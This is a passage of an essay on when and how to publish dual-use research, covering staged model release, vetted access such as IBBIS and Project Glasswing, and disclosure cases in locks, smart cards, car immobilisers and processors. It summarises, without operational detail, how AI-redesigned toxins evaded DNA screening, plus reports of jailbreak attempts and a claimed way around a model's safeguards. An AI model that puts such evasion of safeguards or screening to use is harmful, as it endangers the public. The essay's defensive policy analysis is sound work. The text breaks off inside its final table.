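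The team published in stages. In June 2019 it released the code and the smaller models, but gave the largest model's weights only to researchers who applied, approving more than 30 teams. Zellers called this "far from ideal", because checking applicants took time and his team had set the rules alone. He wanted the research community to agree on rules that would discourage anyone from releasing an attack before a defence. On 17 September the team made the largest model public because several months had passed and other large models were already available, according to the notes published with the code, *Grover* (2019).

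### CTRL and the comparison with security research

The American software company Salesforce released all the weights of its language model CTRL in September 2019, without withholding a larger version. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with 1.63 billion parameters, the largest released publicly at the time. Users could steer its output with codes that specified, for example, a product review or a horror story.

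Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist and one of the paper's authors, at first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe note that by the time of CTRL he accepted that they were, but thought the danger was a reason for more openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares the release to information security research, where researchers need access to tools to expose and guard against misuse.

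Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison with software holds, because no patch can remove people's willingness to believe plausible text. If everyone is told to be more suspicious, they may also stop believing things that are true. Socher's argument therefore depends on whether open access would lead to a good detector or some other defence, which the comparison cannot show.

Before the release, Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce asked experts at the Partnership on AI to review it and considered how people might misuse the model. They also published a code of conduct and asked users to email them about how they were using the model. The code was not legally binding, and a propagandist was unlikely to email. But the request was partly meant to reveal harms that honest users caused by accident, and it might have done so. The outside review is the most useful precedent, because it could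 have stopped a bad release without requiring a long embargo.

### "Someone else will publish"

Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers deciding whether to publish should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" and ignore whether another group is about to release the same thing, even if that makes withholding a result seem pointless. Suppose five laboratories have each built the same dangerous model. Each may publish because it expects the others to, but if all five held back, none would have that reason to publish.

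Something like this happened in 2019, when the Brown students used Grover's code to build their model and argued that releasing it was reasonable because others could do the same. About three weeks later, the Grover team cited other public models when it released its largest one. Each group could truthfully say that it was adding little to what was already available, but together they made large language models much easier to get.

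The field had shown some restraint before that. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet nobody had published a full-size model. Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large version, and AI21 Labs had released only a small version of its own model. This restraint ended when two students disagreed with it and published a full-size model. The main weakness of the rule that Shevlane and Dafoe propose is that it depends on every group holding back, so a single exception can undo the work of the rest.

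The rule makes most sense before anyone has published. Expecting someone to publish a model is a much weaker reason to release it than the fact that anyone can already download a copy, especially when the developers who expect publication are the ones most likely to publish.

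## Giving details only to vetted people

Waiting for a countermeasure, setting a deadline and releasing in stages are all ways of eventually making the details public. Some results may never be safe for everyone to have. Supporters of vetted access therefore focus more on who should receive the details than on when to release them. They would publish a warning that the danger exists, and give the details only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked.

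The argument for giving details only to vetted people is that few people need them, so a warning is enough for everyone else. Vetting can be useful without being perfect. A thief who wanted to know how to get past a burglar alarm could pose as an engineer, but would have to give a name and risk arrest.

Biologists wanted a way to do this long before one existed. In 2012, the US advisory board hoped to share the H5N1 details selectively, but nobody could set up a system in time. Keim later suggested that a neutral third party could have held the type H sequence.

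Vetted access can come before public release or replace it. If the vetted people can make the details harmless, as when a software company fixes a flaw, they can then be published. Otherwise, the details may stay restricted permanently.

### The Paraphrase Project

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Their sequence determines the protein's shape, which largely determines what it does. Someone who designs a protein on a computer usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. These companies compare orders with known dangerous sequences before making the DNA.

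In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They wanted to know whether freely available AI tools could change a toxin's sequence but keep its shape, so that screening software would miss it. They generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin on a computer and asked DNA companies to run them through their screening software.

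Virtually all of the versions passed screening, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Jake Beal, whose team makes one of the screening programs, said that 10,000 versions went through "like a hot knife through butter". At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official, held up the study and told Horvitz that he probably didn't want to distribute it.

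The researchers treated the discovery like a software flaw and told only a small group of companies and officials. Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening programs had a patch within a week or two. But a patch that recognised reworded ricin might have missed other reworded toxins, so the group extended the test to 72 proteins, made up of 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. The confidential work took ten months. In July 2024 the group described the flaw and the fix to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade body that now has more than 40 members in ten countries.

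The full test used about 76,000 designs. Before the patches, the software flagged nearly all the dangerous proteins in their natural form but did much worse on the redesigned versions. Results varied between programs, and some caught almost none of the designs that seemed most likely to work. After the patches, the software missed about 3% of variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

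That 3% is a share of computer designs, and nobody knows how many of them would be poisonous, because the team made none of them. It judged which were likely to work from their predicted shapes. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, take it as evidence that the tools tested may be unable to change a protein enough to evade the patched software without also stopping the protein from working. Attempts to order dangerous proteins also seem to be very rare. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried.

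The group held back even the warning until the patches were in use. This departs from the usual argument for vetted access, but a poisoner would have learned what to try from a warning that AI could get toxins past the screening, and the public could not have acted on it. Withholding the warning from DNA companies outside the group is harder to justify, because they could have used the first patch, and the consortium heard about the problem only about nine months after the discovery.

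### Why this case had a patch

The group could patch the screening software, even though toxins such as ricin remained just as poisonous, because someone who designs a toxin on a computer still has to get it made. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, points out that biological designs cannot hurt anyone until they exist physically. DNA companies are a convenient place to stop them, since there are relatively few of these companies and they can all install the same improved software. Voice cloning has no similar checkpoint, because the fraudster's own computer produces the finished fake.

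The patch protects people only where a supplier screens its orders, and it may not last. In 2026 Wittmann and colleagues tested four patched programs on short pieces of redesigned genes, because someone might try to order a gene in parts. Two programs handled pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) without further changes. US guidance recommended that software handle this length by October 2026. A third program missed too many dangerous pieces, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of both did better, but scores at 50 nucleotides still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means labelling every sequence correctly and 0 is no better than guessing.

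All four programs recognise a dangerous protein by its resemblance to a natural one. Wittmann and colleagues expect the programs to become ineffective if AI tools become able to design working toxins that resemble nothing in nature. Screening software would then have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, and none that can do this is ready for use. Diggans would like the original test repeated every six months.

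### How IBBIS decides who gets the data

Deciding how to publish took longer than making the patch. Wittmann said the team wrote its paper within a month, then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to include and how to release it. Some of the experts the team consulted wanted everything published so that people could build defences, while others thought the details should never be released.

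The team released a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024. *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to The Tech. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the team wanted to keep poisoners from reproducing it. Peer reviewers also asked for some of the details the team had left out.

The solution was to let IBBIS hold those details and decide who could see them. *Science* accepted this and published the paper on 2 October 2025. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that, as far as he knows, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

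The authors first asked how much each piece of information would help someone who already had the free design tools. Much of it would add little, so the *Science* paper includes a good deal that the preprint left out. They sorted the rest into three tiers. The redesigned sequences would save an attacker some work. A list of which ones the software had flagged would save more, because it would reveal which ones got through. The code that produced the designs also went into a restricted tier, although people building better screening software may need it.

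Applicants give IBBIS their name, affiliation and reason for wanting the data, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Alexanian said the process should let most people in and focus on reasons to exclude someone. Applicants without an institution can explain why they don't have one, and IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can dispute.

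Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely. The rules allow the data to be declassified when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. These provisions address two problems from the type H affair, in which other scientists had no agreed way to request the sequence and nobody had arranged to preserve it long term. Wittmann and colleagues used IBBIS again for the data behind their 2026 study, and Alexanian said other researchers were discussing similar arrangements.

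### Restricting the data that models learn from

IBBIS controls results that already exist. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, would start earlier, with the laboratory data that developers use to train biological AI models. They propose five *Biosecurity Data Levels*:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
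|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people more contagious, more severe or harder to treat | Approval of the particular use |
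| 4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

Nearly all biological data would be at level 0. At the top two levels, researchers would work in a *trusted research environment*, a secure computer system to which they send their programs. The data stays there, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way.

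Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. But when some of the proposal's authors trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data that had been left out, its performance improved. Leaving data out of a published model therefore achieves little if anyone can download the data and train the model on it.

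Much of that data is already public, so the proposal covers only new data. A scientist would classify an experiment before collecting results, and a committee would review the classification. This avoids having to recall data that people have already copied, but it protects against future models only if they need the new data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will do, and that their proposal would need revision if such models became good enough. The proposal would also need other countries to adopt similar rules.

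If the scheme worked, developers could worry less about publishing the weights of biological models, because outsiders would lack the data to make them dangerous. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter instead proposes restricting the tools themselves.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In biology a committee can give vetted people a file, while an AI developer can let them use a model without giving them the weights. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. The company gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which introduced the scheme, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

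The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified. He noted that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

The partners found flaws much faster than anyone fixed them. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but gave no total for how many the partners had fixed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

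Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and published more detailed figures for these:

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software | Number by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
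| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some that Anthropic reported without checking, at the maintainers' request.)

Maintainers had patched about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count missed some patches. But maintainers were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used a model that was already public to patch more than 2,100 flaws. For many organisations, then, finding people to write and check patches was a bigger obstacle than getting access to Mythos Preview.

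On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone under the name Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems called *classifiers* watch for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic reserved the most dangerous abilities for people it had vetted. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the restrictions on hacking, and Anthropic planned to let some biologists use a version without the restrictions on biology and chemistry.

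Anthropic made the general release depend on its classifiers and did not wait for maintainers to finish patching. Under its policy at the time, a maintainer who received a report in mid-May had until August to fix the flaw. Not waiting was reasonable if the classifiers worked, because the public version would then be little help in attacking flaws that remained unpatched.

### How large the lead was

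The restriction would have given defenders little time if other developers were about to release equally capable models. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it, two skills that people often confuse.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into a single index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had found the two models about equal, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

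It was less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may have come from more searching rather than from the model's skill. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that its main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

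A developer seven months ahead of a trend may have rivals less than seven months behind, because they may be ahead of the trend too, as OpenAI was. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Tom Uren was more pessimistic in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026).

Even a short head start for defenders was probably worthwhile. The public went without the model for nine weeks, and in that time Mozilla alone fixed hundreds of flaws. The evidence does not support a much longer restriction on those grounds, because the backlog of patches was growing and more time with the model would not have increased the hours maintainers could work each day.

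### Who chooses, and who is left out

The obvious candidates to do the vetting usually have an interest in the result. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and its partners included some of the world's largest companies. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper, describes the scheme as limited to "a few major technology companies". It is sensible to start with large companies, because a flaw in an operating system affects everyone who uses it. But a small hospital also runs software that only its own staff understand, and those staff had no comparable tool.

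In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

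IBBIS is more independent of the company whose data it holds, but Microsoft pays for the scheme through an endowment, and Alexanian co-wrote the *Science* paper. These ties matter most if a critic of the paper applies for the data. Giving reasons for each refusal helps, but letting applicants appeal to someone outside IBBIS would help more.

Bloomfield and colleagues would put an independent board of experts in charge of the rules for virus data, rather than the scientists or the agencies that fund them. They also want guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They cite as a warning the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data, which can take months to answer and have made decisions that scientists found arbitrary. When a disease is spreading, a delay can do as much damage as a refusal, so the proposal would lift restrictions on data about any virus causing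 a major outbreak.

A government can also overrule the vetting. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 was released, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company, from both that model and the new Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the defenders it had vetted to use Mythos 5. Access returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

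The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process. Whether or not the method was dangerous, nationality was a poor test of who should have the model, because it admitted any American criminal with an account while excluding foreign engineers who were defending important software.

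### Leaks and copies

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each has a 1% chance of leaking the details in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 10 recipients and about 87% with 200. So a scheme that admits everyone with a good reason may do little more than delay publication.

The harm a leak can do depends on what the recipients hold. Someone who downloads redesigned toxin sequences from IBBIS can copy them, and the only safeguard is a signed promise. Glasswing partners used a model that stayed under Anthropic's control, so a dishonest partner could misuse it for a while but could not pass on the weights. Anthropic also keeps usage records for 30 days, which helps it notice misuse and cut off the user. A trusted research environment offers similar protection for data, and IBBIS could use one for its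 most sensitive tier.

News of the model's existence leaked in March, before the announcement, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Powers Project Glasswing Cybersecurity Consortium*. The leak did little to help attackers, who could not use the model, but it shows why a plan for vetted access should assume that the warning will come out early.

### Whether access widens

A temporary restriction can easily become permanent, because nobody gets blamed for keeping a file locked. IBBIS has a procedure for declassification but has set no date for it. The sequences are dangerous mainly because they can evade screening, so a natural test for releasing them would be whether current software catches them all. The committee could check this each year with little effort.

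Anthropic quickly widened access to its models from about 50 organisations to about 200, and then to everyone, with classifiers. Only vetted users could use the version without the restrictions on hacking, but Anthropic planned to let more cybersecurity organisations apply for it.

Anthropic sensibly made general release depend on having strong enough safeguards against misuse. The weakness of this rule is that the company decides when they are strong enough. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built such safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. It had been testing them for weeks, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks, but outsiders had no published standard for judging it.

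### Whether outsiders can check

Outsiders did get some chance to test the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of attempts, participants in a public contest found no *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets around the safeguards on a wide range of requests. Anthropic disclosed at the launch that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards one in a short initial test. The institute had also examined Mythos Preview, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. This is good evidence that the danger was real, because the institute had nothing to gain from advertising the model.

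Most of the other evidence came from Anthropic or from partners it had given free access. They could not publish the flaws they found until users had installed the patches, so for months readers had to rely on totals. Epoch AI had only public evidence and could not tell how much of the increase in discovered flaws came from spending. A researcher with access to Mythos Preview and an older model could have given both the same budget and the same code, then counted the flaws each found. Giving a few places to independent researchers, and letting them publish totals that the developer dislikes, would add little risk to a scheme that already has 200 members.

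The Paraphrase Project gave outsiders more information. Alexanian recalled that protein designers who read the preprint found it more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity, many of which had contained little data. But largely the same team ran the 2026 test of the patched software, and so far the evidence that the patches work comes mainly from that team. IBBIS can provide the data for an independent test, and the value of the arrangement depends a good deal on whether anyone requests that data.

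## Whether a defence can be made and spread

The Paraphrase Project could justify its months of secrecy because DNA companies used the time to patch their software. A delay achieves much less if nobody can make a defence, or if the defence reaches few of the people at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 framework for considering this before publication lists the factors that determine whether a result will help attackers more than defenders.

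### The Shevlane and Dafoe framework

Publication gives attackers little if they would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call *counterfactual possession*. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from each other. (Their whole-field rule excludes the chance that another researcher will publish it.)

Attackers also have to come across the paper, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Publication therefore gives the most help to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. The width of this range of skill depends on the result. It extends down to people with hardly any skill if the paper comes with a working exploit, and up to almost the level of the discoverers if only a handful of scientists could have made the discovery.

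Defenders may also have the knowledge already, or be unable to use it. A warning is most valuable when they did not know about the danger. A large program has many hidden flaws, so the vendor usually learns something new from a report about one of them. But if a technology has a single obvious misuse, defenders have probably thought of it, and warning them adds little.

Some knowledge is much more useful for attack than for defence. A design for a uranium centrifuge helps a government build a bomb but does not help its neighbours build better bunkers. Attackers can also learn from defensive research, for example by studying a detector to find out how to evade it.

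The other factors are how many more people would work on a defence after publication, whether an effective one is possible, and how hard it would be to spread. An effective defence may be impossible because the weakness is fundamental to the system, nobody can detect the attack, or the attack is too powerful. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of drone attacks on oil facilities, which in 2020 had no cheap and effective defence. A drone can approach too many parts of a site from too many directions for anyone to simply block its path. A defence is easier to spread when one organisation can install it for everyone than when many people each have to buy new equipment or change their habits.

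The framework covers only security. Openness also speeds up science and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, and these benefits might justify publishing a result that makes attacks somewhat easier. The framework also has no scale for weighing the factors against each other, so two people could agree about every factor and still disagree about whether to publish.

### A software flaw and a cloned voice

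An ordinary flaw in a photo app and a voice-cloning model published with its weights come out very differently:

| Factor | Flaw in a photo app | Voice-cloning model used for fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Quite likely, since finding a flaw is usually easier than making a scientific discovery | Well-funded groups would, but most telephone fraudsters would not |
| Could they use it? | Only with some skill, unless the report includes a working exploit | Yes, once somebody adds a simple interface |
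| Would defenders learn anything new? | Yes, the vendor may not know about this flaw | Little from a warning, since the misuse is obvious, but the model could help them build detectors |
| Is there an effective defence? | Yes, a patch removes the flaw | Only partial ones, such as calling back on a known number |
| What would it cost to spread? | Little, because many programs update automatically | A great deal, because millions of people would have to treat telephone calls differently |

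Nearly every factor makes it safer to publish the flaw than the model, provided the vendor gets a private warning first. The laboratory could reduce the risk by withholding the code and weights, at least until someone else built an easy-to-use tool from the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest that researchers put extra work into defensive tools and guidance, and publish these more freely than the rest of their research. For example, the voice laboratory might give banks a guide to the checks a cloned voice can pass.

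### Where the comparison with software fails

Shevlane and Dafoe divide the systems that attackers exploit into digital, physical and social ones, and think digital systems are generally the easiest to change on a large scale. AI often interferes with social systems because it can do things that people expect only humans to do, such as writing to a stranger, speaking on the telephone or playing online poker. Computer security has a similar problem with passwords, because a vendor can fix a program for all its users but cannot make them choose passwords that are hard to guess.

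A good detector might make up for this, but OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 was too weak to work alone, and attackers can practise against any detector they can run. A bank that screens calls to its own staff can keep its detector private, but a detector meant to protect the public might have to run on millions of telephones. A fraudster could then buy a phone and test each fake on it before calling.

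General warnings can make people reject what is genuine as well as what is fake, a drawback Shevlane and Dafoe saw with generated text. Suppose a town's residents receive 1,000 genuine calls a year from relatives who urgently need money, and 20 fake ones. If a warning makes them refuse three-quarters of the fake calls and a tenth of the genuine ones, it prevents 15 frauds but leaves 100 relatives without help. Specific advice, such as to call back on a known number, does less damage than general suspicion, but it doesn't help a grandson who has lost his phone and is calling from a stranger's.

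In computer security, people often defend disclosure by saying that it lets users decide for themselves what to do. This makes sense if users can install an update or switch to another program. Disclosure is less helpful when they have no good way to avoid the danger.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They do not count the cases, and they expect good technical or institutional defences against some misuses of AI. Still, their argument shows that researchers cannot assume publishing a machine learning result will help defenders just because publishing software flaws usually does.

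Computer security researchers have also found flaws in locks, cards and cars that no update could fix. These cases are a closer comparison for a harm without a patch, because the defence was expensive and slow to spread. They are still easier to defend against than voice cloning in one respect, because each product had an owner who could in principle replace it.

### Master-keyed locks

Many offices and blocks of flats have locks that open with either their own key or a master key for the whole building. In 2002 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, found that anyone with the key to one such lock could make the master key.

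From that autumn Blaze quietly sent details to people in the lock trade, the police and the security profession. The public warning followed in January 2003. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, Blaze (2003) explained that the details could no longer be kept secret because criminals seemed to be passing them around. Blaze conceded that the only simple and fully effective defence was to stop using master keys, but listed partial defences, such as buying a more resistant design or dividing a building into several systems so that each master key opens fewer doors.

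Locksmiths were furious with Blaze, who recounts in *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003) that most of their letters complained both that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. Some people sent death threats, and a trade magazine invited prominent locksmiths to denounce him in monthly editorials.

Both complaints could be true, although Blaze thought they cancelled each other out. Robert Darlington, a former locksmith, wrote in *Re* (2003), a mailing-list message about the paper, that every locksmith who had taken the trade association's course on master keys knew such techniques. A tenant with a grudge against a neighbour probably had not taken the course and is in the Goldilocks zone, able to follow a published method but unlikely to invent it.

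The locksmiths' better argument, as Blaze later summarised it, was that fixing the locks would be so troublesome and expensive that everyone was better off if the trade kept quiet. He rejected this but admitted that silence had "kind of worked" for about a hundred years. The argument was also paternalistic. According to Sassaman (2003), in *[IP] Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, the prevailing opinion in physical security was that customers were not the best judges of the threats they faced.

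Keeping the attack secret, however, reduced demand for better locks. Blaze pointed out that designs that resisted it already existed but had sold poorly because customers did not know why they might need them. He had heard that the industry had known about the weakness for over half a century without warning its customers. Schneier (2003) writes in *Locks and Full Disclosure* that both locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century. A few more months of private warning would probably not have changed the industry's behaviour.

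Blaze believed that students and professional burglars had long used similar methods, but gave no figures, so it is unclear whether publication led to more break-ins. Publication did let individuals protect themselves. When a friend moves into a flat with a master-keyed lock, Blaze advises replacing it with a single-key lock. The friend can do this without the landlord's budget or a new system for the whole building, but has to know about the problem.

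### The MIFARE Classic card

The MIFARE Classic, made by the Dutch company NXP, is a contactless chip that transport companies used in tickets and many organisations used in door passes. On 7 March 2008 researchers at Radboud University Nijmegen cloned one. The university told the Dutch government that day and NXP two days later. On 12 March the university warned the public but withheld the details until a conference in October.

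The government responded to the warning that weekend by tightening entry procedures at sensitive buildings, and some ministries later added further checks at their doors. These measures did not repair the chip, but a cloned card is less useful when a guard looks at the visitor's face.

NXP wanted the researchers to wait until 2010. The researchers sent NXP their paper in June, and in July the company asked a court to prevent publication. Fred Rausch, an NXP director, complained in DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) that the paper would come out before the company had time to take extra security measures. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008) reports NXP's estimate that some users would need months to change their systems and others would need years.

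The court in Arnhem ruled for the university on 18 July. It held that a ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression, which a court may restrict only for a pressing and convincingly demonstrated social need. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) stressed that the judge also thought the university had acted with due care. In the court's view, any damage to NXP came from making and selling a defective chip, not from the article.

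Schneier (2008), in *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer in the Long Run*, called this "exactly right". It is a fair judgment about who should pay for the damage, but it does not settle when to publish. If a thief could not have cloned a card without the article, publishing it later might have prevented the harm.

Replacing the cards took years. After the October publication, ITSO, the body that oversees smart cards in British transport, ordered an end to new MIFARE Classic cards after 2009 and the withdrawal of all existing ones by the end of 2016, according to Electronic Payments International. Transport for London planned to replace more than a million pensioners' passes first, NFC Times reported. It introduced its stronger cards in 2010, according to an official notice from the authority.

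Other owners did less. The Dutch transport system moved to a newer version of the MIFARE Classic that resisted one of the attacks but kept the same weak cipher (the method that scrambles the data). Well over a decade after the court case, Teuwen's *MIFARE Classic* describes the cards as still widely used and vulnerable.

The known abuse was modest. In early 2014 the Dutch system was blocking a few dozen manipulated cards a day, and fraud was much lower than it had been with paper tickets and no gates. This evidence covers only transport, and someone who enters an office with a cloned pass may leave no sign that the pass was false.

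### The Megamos car immobiliser

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless it recognises a chip in the key. In 2012 researchers, some from the same Nijmegen group, found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, an immobiliser chip in many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo cars. They told the chip's manufacturer, EM Microelectronic, in November and planned to publish in August 2013.

The usual delay before publication was about six weeks for software and six months for hardware, according to Communications of the ACM (2013), so EM's nine months was generous. But the chip passed through several companies. Thales had designed the algorithm (the chip's secret procedure for recognising a car), EM built it into a chip, Delphi used the chip in an immobiliser, and Volkswagen put the immobiliser in its cars. Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013, about half a year after EM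 and less than three months before publication.

Volkswagen sued in England, where one of the researchers now worked. On 25 June the High Court temporarily prohibited the researchers from publishing the algorithm. The judge acknowledged the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". He accepted that the researchers were not to blame for Volkswagen being told late, but thought they should have agreed to wait longer. He dismissed their talk of "responsible disclosure" as self-justification.

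Robert Carolina, a lawyer, and Kenneth Paterson, a cryptographer, thought that the judge had misunderstood the practice, in which researchers fix the publication date at the start (quoted in Barnold Law, 2013). They also doubted that the ban would keep the algorithm from thieves. The researchers had extracted it from a car-key programming tool that anyone could buy for about €1,000, and the court had heard that a laboratory could recover it from the chip for about €50,000.

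Carolina and Paterson are right about the deadline, but the judge had a point about Volkswagen. A deadline puts pressure only on companies that know about it. EM could change the chip but could not recall cars, and the researchers heard little from it for months. Warning the car manufacturers in November as well would have given them as much time as EM had and might have avoided the lawsuit.

The full paper, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015), appeared in August 2015 and describes three attacks. Two depended on badly chosen settings, and the researchers understood that measures had been taken against them. Careful owners with a suitable device could protect their own keys against one of these two. The third attack exploited the cipher itself, and preventing it would require a complete redesign. The researchers were surprised that car makers were reluctant to switch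 to better chips, which cost at most a dollar more, in cars that could sell for over $50,000.

Thieves may already have had their own methods. Local police had told the researchers about unexplained car thefts, and strongly suspected that thieves were using electronic devices sold for diagnosing faults. This does not show that anyone was exploiting this chip, but banning an academic paper would have done little to stop a gang that already owned such a device.

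### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown, the processor flaws that Project Zero kept private for 216 days, allow a malicious program to read passwords and other data it should not be able to access. Nobody can replace the processor in every computer, but changes to operating systems and other software can make the flaws harder to exploit. SecurityWeek reported that the companies involved said the embargo was long because the flaws and the defences against them were complex.

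The warning reached defenders at very different times. Project Zero told the chip companies Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017, but an Intel document obtained by TechTarget shows that Intel first told computer manufacturers on 29 November. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, did not hear until late December. CERT/CC and the US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws only when the public did.

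The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but had to move the date to 3 January because, according to SecurityWeek, outside experts noticed that Microsoft and Linux developers were preparing patches for a serious processor flaw. Early discovery is a risk whenever a defence requires a lot of visible work, especially on open-source code.

Those who had heard late or not at all were unprepared. FreeBSD could not estimate when its patches would be ready, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*. DigitalOcean, which rents computers to other businesses, told customers that Intel's strict embargo had made it harder to understand how they might be affected.

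Intel defended not telling the government about the flaws by saying it had "no indication" that attackers had exploited them (MacRumors, 2018). That is a good reason to delay publication, but a poor one for not telling the people who protect essential services. Intel had not analysed the danger to critical infrastructure because it did not think industrial control systems were at risk. A government team could have checked that assumption.

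### What the delays achieved

| Flaw in | From private warning to full details | Defence achieved by then | What still needed replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master-keyed locks | A few months | No new one reported | Locks, building by building |
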